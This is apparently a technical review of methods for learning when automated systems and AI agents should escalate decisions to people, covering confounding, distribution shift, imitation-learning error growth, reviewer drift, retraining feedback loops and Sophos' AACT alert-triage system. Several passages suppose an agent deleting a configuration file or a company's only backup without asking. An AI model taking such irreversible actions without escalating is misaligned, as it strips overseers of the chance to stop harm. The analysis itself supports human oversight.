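Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, assume that hidden facts exist but have limited influence. They express the limit as a number Γ of at least 1. Once hidden facts are taken into account, the odds that a person chose a given action may be up to Γ times higher or lower than the log suggests. A weight W calculated from the log could then be anywhere between

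1 + (W − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ × (W − 1).

With Γ = 2, a weight of 100 becomes a range from 50.5 to 199. The method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in that range, and it can leave cases to people who may know more than the log contains.

In the simplest example, people use a fact the log does not record to choose between two treatments, and patients gain 1.2 on average. Giving everyone the first treatment would yield only 1.0. It looks better in the log, where patients who received it gained 1.6 on average, because people gave it mostly to the patients it suited. With Γ = 4, the lowest average gain from giving it to everyone that is consistent with the log is 1.0. This is below 1.2, so the method correctly leaves the choice to people.

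Gao and Yin also tested the method on data about loan applicants and stroke patients, with simulated decision makers who had hidden information. The method did best when Γ matched the true strength of the confounding. Setting Γ too high made the results worse, but still better than never approving a loan or never giving the treatment. In a fully synthetic test with three decision makers, setting Γ too low removed the improvement.

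The method therefore assumes a limit on the size of hidden confounding instead of assuming there is none. Gao and Yin suggest that domain knowledge or data can help set Γ. In the maintenance example, no finite Γ would be large enough, because the phone call completely determines whether an analyst reviews the alert.

### Examining cases that nobody reviewed

Experts can sometimes judge what would have happened. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after surviving a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew life support or a fatal complication occurred, so nobody could see whether the brain would have recovered. Three to five experts read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment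 had continued.

Two of the study's neural networks ranked the other 1,068 patients almost equally well, scoring 0.882 and 0.884 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But for the patients without a known outcome, the first network's estimates differed from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average and the second's by only 5, a gap the ranking scores did not show. Training the second network to agree with the experts also made its probabilities much less accurate for patients with known outcomes, raising its Brier score from 0.116 to 0.407.

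This approach assumes that the experts' estimates are good. Shen and colleagues treat them as beliefs rather than true outcomes. If the experts are as pessimistic as the doctors who stopped treatment, a model that learns from them will make pessimistic predictions too.

Security teams can often do better, because an analyst may still be able to investigate an alert that the system would have closed. Picking such alerts at random deals with both overlap and hidden confounding, because the team sets the chance of review itself. Every weight is then known, and no hidden fact influences the choice. In the running example, reviewing a random 1% of the 98,000 cases that people let through would cost 980, slightly less than one miss. But it would find only 0.8 costly cases on average, with a 45% chance of finding none, so the team may need many such rounds, or a higher rate for the kinds of case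 it knows least about. Random reviews can also measure how often misses occur, but both uses depend on reviewers recognising harm.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses how long this kind of learning should continue. The decision maker accepts or rejects a series of similar cases and sees an outcome only after accepting. Accepting yields 1 − c if the case is a success and −c if it is a failure, and rejecting yields nothing. The model fits escalation if accepting means reviewing, a success means finding harm, and c is the cost threshold, R/C.

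If the chance of harm is unknown, some reviews are worthwhile even when the estimated chance is below c, because their results improve later decisions. The cut-off starts low and rises towards c as evidence accumulates. When future savings count for less than present ones, the best policy may eventually stop reviewing this kind of case, which ends the supply of evidence about it. When the aim is the best average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of review. The risk in Wei's model also never changes, which makes stopping safer than it would be for a team whose attackers adapt.

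## What goes wrong when the cases, the people or the system change?

A policy that learns once from a log and then runs unattended depends on the chance of harm staying the same, as Wei's analysis does. It also depends on its own decisions not altering the cases it receives later, and on its reviewers staying as accurate as they were when the log was recorded.

### New cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the logged cases and the cases the policy handles in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) takes its main types of shift from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who distinguish them by which probabilities change.

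| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of case is | The chance of harm for given features | A company opens an office abroad, and foreign sign-ins multiply |
| Prior probability shift | The base rate | The mix of features among harmful cases, and among harmless ones | Attackers send five times as many of their usual phishing emails |
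| Concept shift | The chance of harm for given features | Often the features themselves | Attackers start using a program that used to be safe |

A changed base rate is the easiest to correct. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' theorem. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the base rate moves from π to π′ and the old model gives a case the probability h, the new probability h′ satisfies

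h′/(1 − h′) = [h/(1 − h)] × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Suppose the base rate in the running example rises from 0.2% to 1%, which multiplies every case's odds of harm by 5.04. In the two-group example, the risk rises from 0.9% to 4.4% in the higher-risk group and from 0.025% to 0.126% in the lower-risk group. Both are now above the cost threshold of 0.1%, so every case should go to a person. Escalating only the higher-risk group would cost about 120,600 per 100,000 cases, compared with 100,000 for reviewing everything. The organisation can correct for the change without retraining the model by lowering the cut-off on the old scores from 0.1% to 0.02%.

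This correction works for a model that predicts harm but not for a policy copied from human choices, because a change in the number of attacks doesn't change how people responded to the same features in the past.

The correction is valid only if harmful and harmless cases each look the way they did before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more patients are ill but the illness produces the same symptoms. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that such corrections may fail when the features within each class change as well.

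For example, suppose the base rate only doubles, to 0.4%, but all 200 additional costly cases look like cases in the lower-risk group. The formula gives that group a risk of 0.05%, so the system keeps acting alone. The true risk is about 0.275%, and acting alone on the group costs 220,000, while reviewing it would cost 80,000. The subclass paper's remedy treats each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses whose shares can change. This can help if the new attacks resemble some already in the log.

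A base-rate change can also cause a previously harmless error to change decisions. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the log-odds stays the same size after correcting for the new base rate. If the model had put the lower-risk group at 0.0125% instead of 0.025%, that error would have changed no decisions at the old base rate. At a base rate of 1%, the corrected estimate is 0.063% instead of 0.126%, and the system wrongly acts alone on the whole group.

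An organisation often doesn't know the new base rate, because outcome labels arrive late or never. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. Their method starts with the old base rate, uses it to correct the score of every new case, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They tested it with a neural network trained on equal numbers of cases from two artificial classes. When the first class made up only 10% of 1,000 new cases, the method estimated its share at 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Across ten runs at each share they tried, a statistical test detected every change in the base rate and gave no false alarms when the share stayed at 50%.

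These results are good for large changes between common classes. But an error of 4.7 percentage points is almost five times a base rate of 1%, so the results don't show that the method could detect a rise from 0.2% to 1%. The method also needs fairly accurate initial probabilities. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also describes how an organisation can use the ratio of new to old class shares to weight the old examples and retrain.

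### Confidence about a kind of case the model never saw

Under covariate shift, the chance of harm for given features stays the same, so a model that was right about every kind of case would stay right. But the model may be wrong about kinds that were rare or absent in the log. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that training to minimise prediction loss does not constrain predictions for situations absent from the training data. Those predictions depend on how the model happens to extend the patterns it found elsewhere.

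Suppose a logistic regression learns from alerts about programs that have been on a network for up to 8 months. It gives a new program log-odds of harm of −4 and subtracts 0.5 for each month on the network. The estimated risk falls from 1.8% at first to 0.03% after 8 months. For a program that has been there for 20 months, the estimate is 0.00008%, although the log contains no such program. If the maker stopped issuing security fixes after a year, the program may be riskier than a new one.

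A rule that escalates only when the model's confidence is low would miss this case, because the model's confidence is higher here than for any case in the log. A separate check on whether the features fall within the range of the training data would catch it.

Concept shift is harder to detect because the features may look normal. If attackers start using a trusted program, its alerts can look the same as last year's. A team can detect the change only from new outcome labels, and it gets none if it closes all alerts about that program.

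### One missed escalation can lead to others

An AI agent makes many decisions in a task, and each action changes what it has to deal with next. If the people in the log always stopped an agent from deleting a configuration file, the log contains no steps in which the file is missing. A policy trained to copy their choices that fails to escalate the deletion then has to continue from a state it has no examples of, so it may well miss the next escalation too.

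Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast such errors can accumulate. Let a task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the copy chooses differently from people in the states that people reached. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(copy) ≤ J(people) + T²ε.

Until the copy first chooses differently from people, it meets the same states they would. The chance that this first difference comes at a given step is at most the copy's error rate at that step, and these rates add up to Tε over the task. After the first difference, the copy's cost might be 1 higher than people's at every remaining step, which adds at most T. Multiplying T by Tε gives the bound.

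With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound allows an extra cost of 2.5 per task. If each error affected only its own step, the extra cost would be at most 0.05. If one error spoiled its own step and all later ones, the average extra cost would be about 1.25, or about 4.9 over 100 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) confirms that the extra cost grows with the square of the task length in some problems. It need not grow that fast when mistakes are easy to correct. The bound also measures the learned policy against people, so it excludes any harm that people themselves let through.

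### Collecting choices in the states the system reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers first train a policy on ordinary human choices. They run this policy, record the states it reaches and ask a person what they would have done in each one. They add these answers to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. In early rounds the person can also control some steps, so that a weak policy doesn't spend the whole run in states that a better one would never reach. Finally, the developers keep the policy that does best on validation data.

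If a policy's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the cost of the task if a person makes all the later choices. If people can usually recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 2, the limit for the 50-step task is 0.1 instead of 2.5.

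That condition is a serious limitation for rare costly cases. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, a person who takes over at the next step can't restore it. In the worst case, u grows with T, and the guarantee is no better than the original one.

DAgger also needs a lot of human judgement. A round of 1,000 runs with 50 steps each requires 50,000 answers, which would cost half as much as reviewing every case in the running example. The answers also have to be good, and people who approve most dangerous commands, as the testers of Claude Code did, would make the same mistakes in the new states. The runs should take place in a test environment, because an unfinished policy will miss escalations.

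Recent work on coding agents uses a stronger model as the expert instead of a person. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, found that a small "student" model drifted further from the expert model's states as a task went on. They let the student start each task and switched to the expert at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert found and fixed it. They kept the runs whose code passed all tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a smaller student trained this way solved 14% more problems than one trained by ordinary imitation, and a larger student solved 13% more.

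Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, picked either the student or the teacher at random to act at each turn, and recorded what the teacher would do every time. Their two students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the same set of problems, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. Both studies support collecting choices in the states the learner reaches, but they measure how many tasks an agent completes, not whether it asks for help before a rare and costly action.

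### Low loss on logged behaviour can hide a bad branch

Suwandi proves a related result for agents that plan with a learned model of how their environment responds. Let η be the model's average excess loss on logged behaviour, compared with an ideal predictor. If logged behaviour reaches a state with probability p, the excess loss from that state onwards can be as high as η/p. With an average of 0.001 bits and a state reached once in 1,000 runs, the limit is 1 bit, which is enough for the model to give a 50% chance to something that is certain to happen. Suwandi also constructs a two-step example in which the excess loss equals η/p.

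Planning can lead an agent to such an error because the agent looks for the actions with the best predicted result. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of two-way choices, and the logged choices were random. With 20 choices, any particular sequence appears about once in a million runs. The model predicts a 75% chance of success for one sequence whose true chance is 25%. It correctly predicts a 50% chance for every other sequence. The average excess loss is less than a millionth of a bit, but the agent picks the bad sequence every time and halves its chance of success.

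Suwandi also considers an agent that hands control to a mentor when the predicted value of continuing falls below a threshold. Prediction errors can put this value on the wrong side of the threshold, so the paper raises the threshold by the largest possible error. The agent then never skips a handover that it would make with an ideal predictor. This added margin is larger for states that the logged behaviour reaches less often, and for very rare states it can be so large that the agent always hands over.

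These worst-case theorems are about models of an environment and don't predict how a particular trained network will behave. A copied policy predicts people's choices rather than the environment, but its average agreement with those choices can mislead in the same way.

### How the mix of escalated cases affects reviewers

The people who receive the escalations can also change, partly because of what the system sends them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) measured how three deferral methods choose cases. In a set of chest X-rays where the rare class made up 3.2% of the training data, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare cases when they deferred about 10% of all cases.

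When Pesenti and colleagues removed training examples of one class from three other datasets and retrained the systems, the methods deferred that class more often. Its share of the deferred galaxy images rose from 51% to 90%, from 53% to 91% and from 46% to 67% with the three methods. The share rose from about half to about 90% with all three methods for hate-speech data, and from 6–7% to around 30% for everyday images in ten categories.

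Organisations usually want to send people more of the rare class, but doing so also changes what reviewers expect. To test this effect, researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. Half the images were smooth for one group, 90% for another and 10% for the third. All groups saw images from the same pools, and nobody received feedback.

Participants did worse on whichever class was common. They classified 62% of smooth images correctly when most images were smooth, 72% when half were and 79% when few were. The mix had a highly significant effect on accuracy for each class. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the other two, but these differences were not significant in the statistical model.

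This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In the unbalanced groups, switches to the other answer were wrong more often after longer runs. The lack of feedback may also matter, as it did in Cox's visual search study.

The study shows that a reviewer's accuracy can depend on the escalation policy, so the catch rate q in the rule h > R/(q × C) is not fixed. It is weaker evidence about whether q would rise or fall in practice, because the participants were amateurs, the less common class still made up 10% of the images, and wrong answers harmed nobody. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a policy accurate enough to send reviewers mostly real dangers might lead them to dismiss some of those dangers.

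### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

People's accuracy also changes over a working day, regardless of which cases the system sends them. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built two deferral systems that account for such changes. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a sequence of cases. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases, including whether the expert's last checked answer was right.

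They first tested the systems on everyday images, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators over 50 steps.

| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate rule for each step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

The researchers then replayed 200 real answers from each annotator. The recurrent network beat ordinary learning to defer by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gap could be due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers simulated an expert who tired over a working week, and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. The average ranking score rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 for general patients and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for emergency patients.

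Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of drift. Removing all feedback about the annotators' answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more, by up to 0.58 points, when an annotator's accuracy dropped in a way that did not occur in training.

Mou and colleagues' systems defer less when the expert is tired. This makes sense if all errors cost the same, but it helps much less with rare costly cases, because these are usually still worth escalating to a tired reviewer. If reviewers catch 90% of harm in the morning and 60% in the afternoon, the number of costly cases they miss in the two-group example rises from 18 to 72. Reviewing the 20,000 escalated cases a second time would cost 20,000, so it would be worthwhile if it caught more than 20 of the 72 missed cases.

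### Retraining on choices the model influenced

Retraining on recent data can create a feedback loop, even though it seems the natural response to all these changes. When the system acts alone, no human chooses whether to escalate. If the log records the case as "not escalated", the next model learns from its predecessor's decision as if a human had made it.

Suppose people escalate a certain kind of case 30% of the time, and the system sends a case to them whenever the predicted chance of escalation is at least 20%. The organisation regularly retrains the model on the latest 20 cases of this kind. About 11% of the time, people will by chance have escalated fewer than 4 of the 20. The prediction then falls below 20%, and the system acts alone on every such case. The next 20 cases are all logged as "not escalated", so the prediction falls to zero and stays there. After ten rounds of retraining,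 there is a 68% chance that the system has stopped escalating these cases.

If a policy sends a kind of case to people too often, they keep making new choices on it, and retraining on those choices corrects the error. Escalating too rarely leaves few new choices to learn from, so retraining tends to remove escalations and seldom restores them.

An organisation can leave the system's own decisions out of the training data, as Sophos does with its model's closures. This stops the model from learning from itself, but the data still lacks human choices on the cases the system decided. If cases of that kind later become more dangerous, the training data will still reflect the old judgement.

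Keeping only decisions that turned out well is not enough either. Lauffer and colleagues found that training a coding agent on its own runs could make it much worse, even when they kept only the runs that passed all tests. In some of those runs, the agent read files over and over for long stretches, and training reinforced the habit. Escalation logs have a similar weakness, because an agent that takes an action with a 1% chance of harm without asking gets a good result 99 times out of 100. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the agent should have asked a person in all 99 of those cases too.

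The loop also limits the system's data on its reviewers. Mou and colleagues' system gets feedback on an expert's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring because the expert was tired, it gets no evidence that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to get feedback. In an escalation system, sending people a small random share of every kind of case would also provide new human choices for the kinds that the policy no longer escalates.

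## When is copying human choices good enough?

Copying human choices is most defensible when people usually choose well and a single missed escalation does limited damage. AACT, the alert-triage system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos, comes close to meeting these conditions. In six months of live use, it closed 61% of alerts before an analyst saw them and is known to have completely missed only two security incidents.

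### The case for copying

Human choices can contain information that outcome labels leave out. A hotline worker hears the caller's voice. A security analyst may learn that one customer's scanners constantly set off a certain alert, while the same alert at a quieter company is likely to mean an attack. Choices also reflect what an organisation cares about. Sophos analysts decide whether an alert is important enough to investigate and report to the customer, a broader question than whether anyone acted maliciously.

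A copied policy gets only part of the information workers used. Suppose workers screen in 60% of calls that look identical in the log, because some of the callers sound frightened. The policy can learn the 60% rate, but not which callers sounded frightened.

Choices are also available sooner than outcomes. Sophos analysts triage about 90% of alerts between 1 and 16 minutes after they appear. De-Arteaga and colleagues had to follow each hotline case for 730 days to learn its outcome, and *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a security breach. A policy trained on choices can respond to a new kind of attack on the day analysts start investigating it.

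Choices are plentiful too. Freitas and Gharib released a dataset of 1 million incidents labelled by customers' analysts. There can be less to learn than the number of rows suggests, though. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) used 74,909 alerts with analysts' labels, but its test set had only 503 distinct combinations of features.

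The last advantage of copying is that it needs no cost figures. If people escalate whenever h × C > R, their choices already take the costs into account. A policy that follows the majority would then make the lower-cost choice for every kind of case it can recognise, even if people occasionally make mistakes. This holds only if people apply something like the cost rule, and the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Claude Code did not.

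### How AACT learns from analysts

AACT's most influential features are recent investigation rates. For each category of alert, the system calculates

investigation rate = alerts that analysts investigated / all alerts that analysts resolved,

over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. It does this once for the customer concerned and once for all customers together. It also calculates a rate for every user, machine or program named in the alert and keeps the highest, so one recently compromised account is enough to raise the alert's score. Other features include the share of similar alerts that analysts labelled malicious, the time since the category last appeared, and how late in an attack the suspicious behaviour would normally come. A gradient boosting classifier, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, turns all of this into a probability that an analyst would investigate.

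Suppose analysts investigated 10 of the last 200 alerts in a category, a rate of 5%. If an attack begins and they investigate 15 of the next 20, the one-day rate soon approaches 75%, and the score can rise without retraining. The model also doesn't learn a fixed label for a particular internet address, which may be dangerous one week and harmless the next. This protects AACT against some of the changes that make an ordinary policy copied from human choices go out of date.

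New kinds of alert are a weak point for AACT. If a category or user has no recent history, it sets the rate to zero, the same value it gives a category that analysts always close. Other features may make up for this, and Turcotte and colleagues mention that a Bayesian prior, an assumed starting rate, would be more principled. For rare costly cases, sending anything without a history to a person would be safer.

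### What the tests found

The data covered 1,202,868 alerts from six months. Turcotte and colleagues removed the 728,834 that AACT itself had closed. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034. Every test used alerts newer than the ones used for training.

With a cut-off of 50%, the gradient boosting model identified 78.2% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, had slightly higher overall accuracy (87.7% against 87.0%) but identified only 75.0% of the investigated alerts. Turcotte and colleagues had no cost figures, but they chose gradient boosting because they judged that a missed critical alert harms the business more than a needless review.

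They made another when they set the cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the model would close 34% of the alerts and miss 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated. In live use, AACT closed 61% and missed 1.36%. These results are closer than they look, because the test data excluded the alerts that the running system had already closed, which were 61% of the total. The 34% is a further reduction in the alerts left for people, and brings the total reduction to about 74%.

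Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on a public dataset of simulated attacks, where the labels came from the simulation instead of from analysts. With a cut-off of 50%, AACT missed 9.0% of malicious alerts. A much simpler rule, based only on how often each category of alert had recently proved malicious, missed 12.4% while closing the same share of alerts. AACT therefore missed some attacks even with correct labels, and much of its success came from how often each category had recently proved malicious.

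### How Sophos found the misses

Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise close. Every category has an equal share of the sample, so rare categories make up far more of it than they would in a simple random sample. The analysts' decisions provide the live miss rate and new training examples, so the system still has new human choices to learn from. Turcotte and colleagues don't report the sample size, so the margin of error on the 1.36% miss rate is unknown.

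They calculate that this rate means less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the event behind a missed alert also raised other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Sophos' *A needle in a stack of needles*, which describes a 2026 talk by Labrèche about a very similar model, gives this as the reason a few misses are acceptable.

Repeated alerts can offer a lot of protection, but not when an attack raises only one. The investigations in the AACT data contained 5.4 alerts on average. If the chance of missing each alert is 1.5% and the misses are independent, an attack that raises two alerts is missed about once in 4,400 times. But alerts about the same attack often involve the same user or machine, so they share some of the features that AACT relies on, and one wrong closure can make the next more likely.

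Analysts' mislabelling caused both known incidents that escaped completely. Customers usually report such mistakes in time for Sophos to correct the training data. However, the live investigation rates use the labels as they stand, and the database that stores them is at most five minutes behind. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert at 10:00 can therefore lower the scores of similar alerts by 10:05.

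### Why a low miss rate is not enough

These miss rates measure disagreement with analysts, even in the live sample, because analysts judge those alerts too. If analysts overlook a certain kind of attack, AACT learns to close the alerts it triggers, the analysts who check the sample agree, and the miss rate stays low.

The rate also gives every alert the same weight, whether it comes from a nuisance program or from an attacker about to encrypt a company's files. Turcotte and colleagues counted 4,002 categories of alert, of which 2,246 made up 99.8% of the data. The other 1,756 contained only about 2,400 alerts in total. If analysts would have investigated all of those alerts and AACT closed every one, its miss rate would still be only about 1.5%, provided it made no other mistakes. Some of these categories exist only because of badly formatted data, but a new kind of attack could easily fall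 into one of the others.

Investigations were also common. Analysts investigated 34% of the alerts available for training, compared with a base rate of 0.2% in the running example. Earlier filters had discarded most of the harmless activity. In the two weeks from 2026 that Sophos describes, 211 million alerts remained after grouping and suppression. The model handled only the 138,917 rated high or critical, and closed 57,344 of them. This is good evidence that a model can copy choices about alerts that other software has already marked as serious, but it doesn't cover attacks that raise only low-severity alerts.

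Whether the closures are worthwhile depends on what counts as a loss. In the offline test, closing 34% of the alerts saves about 161,000 reviews and misses about 2,400 alerts, or one miss for every 66 reviews saved. If missing one alert were as bad as doing 1,000 extra reviews, the losses would be 15 times the savings. AACT looks far better if a loss occurs only when a whole incident escapes. It closed about 1.9 million alerts in live use, and two incidents are known to have escaped. Counting only those two, the closures are worthwhile unless one escaped incident is worse than about 900,000 extra reviews.

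Other developers accept no known misses. *REFINE* (2026), which develops written instructions for a language model that triages alerts, aims for the highest accuracy possible with a recall of exactly 1.0, meaning that the model dismisses no real threat. It argues that a needless escalation only stays in the queue, while a miss leaves an intrusion undetected. No finite test can prove that the true miss rate is zero, but the target rules out accepting a known miss to shorten the queue.

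Copying human choices can also be good enough when the policy advises people instead of acting alone. Freitas and Gharib's triage model recommends a verdict to an analyst, who can reject it. The model had 87% precision and only 41% recall, which would be a poor basis for closing incidents automatically.

### Using choices where experts agree

Turcotte and colleagues propose trusting a label more when several analysts have made the same decision about a category. De-Arteaga and colleagues had already developed this idea into a full method, published in *Management Science* in 2025. Their "label amalgamation" trains a model on the expert's decision where experts agree with each other and on the observed outcome elsewhere:

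training label = D if experts consistently agree on cases like this one, and Y otherwise.

Usually only one expert sees each case, so De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate agreement between experts indirectly. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and look for cases where it is very confident. They then use influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more. They treat the experts as consistent if the decisions of many experts push the prediction in the same direction, but not if the prediction depends mostly on one person who happened to handle all the similar cases.

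Merging helps if the agreed choices are wrong less often than the outcome labels they replace. Suppose hotline workers consistently screen in 1,000 calls of one kind. In 900 of them a child is at risk, but only 300 of those children are later placed in foster care. As a label for risk, placement is wrong for 600 calls and the workers' choice is wrong for only 100, so the merged labels are much more accurate.

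The opposite happened in the earlier example, where 40 of 20,000 unreviewed cases were costly and 15 of those later came to light. If people consistently let such cases through, merging marks all 20,000 as harmless and discards the evidence from the 15 known costly cases. An organisation can avoid this loss by never letting a choice people agreed on overwrite a record of confirmed harm.

De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the method to 46,544 real hotline referrals, with foster placement as the observed outcome. They also tested whether the models identified families who received services and allegations that investigators substantiated, and the merged labels improved results on both. They conclude that merging predicts better than using either outcomes or expert decisions alone. Services and substantiation are a sensible test because they are broader signs of need than placement, but they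 depend partly on the judgement of other child-welfare staff, who may share the hotline workers' blind spots.

Shared blind spots are the method's main danger. In a simulation where every expert had the same bias, the model trained on merged labels had a ranking score of 0.602 (0.5 is chance), while a model trained on outcomes alone scored 0.795. Because the experts agreed, the method treated their bias as expertise. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects people from different demographic groups, since a large gap may indicate shared bias. That check can't detect a blind spot unrelated to any recorded group.

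This failure is especially likely with rare costly cases. If analysts close 99.9% of a certain kind of alert, the method measures near-perfect agreement whether the alerts are harmless or the analysts are all missing the same subtle sign.

### Conditions an organisation can check

Before letting a copied policy act alone, the organisation should check whether people recognise each kind of dangerous case it knows about. It can insert test cases with known answers into the normal work, and ask specialists to re-examine a random sample of closed cases with more time and information than the original reviewers had. People don't have to be right every time. If the system closes only alerts that analysts would investigate less than 5% of the time, it will keep open a kind of attack that they investigate 20% of the time, as long as its input features distinguish that attack from harmless alerts.

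The recorded features must also explain people's choices. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model for each judge and found that small, readable formulas could generally capture the judges' decisions. They recommend paying closer attention to the decisions that the formulas don't explain. An escalation system could similarly send a person the kinds of cases where its predictions are often wrong. But a good fit shows only that choices are predictable. For example, a formula that always predicts "approve" would fit the Claude Code testers' choices very well.

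The policy needs enough human escalations of each dangerous kind of case to learn from. The organisation should count them by kind, because a total of 161,886 investigated alerts can include a kind with only one. The policy should escalate by default any kind with few or no human escalations. To keep the counts current, the organisation needs to keep sampling human decisions and log which decisions the system made itself.

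Finally, a missed escalation must do little harm or be recoverable. A security team can check this by counting how many of its past investigations began with a single alert, and how many attacks would have gone undetected if the system had closed every alert in one category. If most attacks would still have raised another alert in time to stop the damage, a copied policy can save a lot of work at modest risk. Copying isn't good enough for an agent that must decide whether to ask permission before deleting a company's only backup, even if it copies people accurately, because the deletion can't be undone.

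## Do methods that count costs do better, and what do they need?

Methods that count costs can do better than a copied policy, but they need information that logs of human choices often lack, such as what happened in each case and how often reviewers are right. In the running example, a policy that predicts harm and applies the cost threshold incurs less than half the cost of the human choices. Researchers have mostly tested such methods where a miss costs far less than 1,000 reviews, and found smaller gains.

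### Predicting errors and applying a threshold

The most direct method estimates the chance that an automated decision is wrong, calibrates that estimate and escalates the case if the result is above the cost threshold. Bachar and colleagues built such a system for content moderation. A language model first judges whether a post or video belongs to a category such as hate or violence. It answers with a single number: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the moderation policy doesn't settle the question. A second, much simpler model then estimates the chance that this answer is right.

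The second model is a ridge regression, a linear model that discourages large coefficients. Its inputs, which Bachar and colleagues call performance predictors, include the language model's probability for its top answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and the confidence expressed in its output text. Answers of 2 and 3 are also inputs, and they suggest who should look at the case. A case with poor evidence can go to a senior reviewer, and one that reveals a gap in the policy can go to the people who write the policy.

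Combining these signals helped most on text. With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the ranking score for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.836 with the best single signal to 0.935 with all of them. Results on videos were mixed, and the score for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.752 to 0.683.

The savings are harder to judge because of how Bachar and colleagues calculate cost. With c_mis as the cost of an uncaught error and c_rev as the cost of a review, their formula is

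cost = c_mis × (missed errors) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (caught errors) + c_rev × (needless escalations).

Catching an error already lowers the first term, because the error is no longer missed. Subtracting c_mis in the second term counts that reduction twice.

By this formula, the GPT-4o-mini system cost $38 on the text dataset, compared with $132 for the best single signal and $127 for trusting every answer. The ordinary total, which adds the cost of reviews to the cost of missed errors, can be calculated from the published numbers. The test set contained 150 errors, so one error costs about $0.85 and one review about $0.54. With 148 escalations and a reported cost of $38, the system must have caught about 100 errors and missed about 50. The reviews cost about $80 and the misses about $42, for a total of $122. That is far below the total of about $219 for the best single signal, but only $5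 below the cost of trusting every answer. For the other six language models tested on this dataset, the same calculation gives totals of about $128 to $164, so trusting every answer would have been at least as cheap.

The low price of an error explains much of this. When a miss costs 1.6 times as much as a review, a review pays for itself only if the answer is at least 64% likely to be wrong, and few answers are. If an error cost twice as much, the same GPT-4o-mini system would cost about $165, while trusting every answer would cost $254. The savings from predicting errors therefore grow quickly as misses become more expensive.

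This doesn't show that the method would work for rare costly cases. About one answer in six was wrong in the text test, while only one case in 500 is costly in the running example. The method also needs the right answer for every training case, including cases the system would normally decide alone. Bachar and colleagues list the cost of these labels as a limitation.

### Learning to defer

Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's mistakes into account. The combined cost is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a decision flips, so Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smooth replacement in 2020.

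Their model gives a score g to each possible answer and one more score, g_⊥, to the option of deferring. The softmax function turns these scores into shares s that add up to 1. If y is the true answer and m is the expert's answer, the loss on a training case is

L = −ln s_y − 1{m = y} × ln s_⊥.

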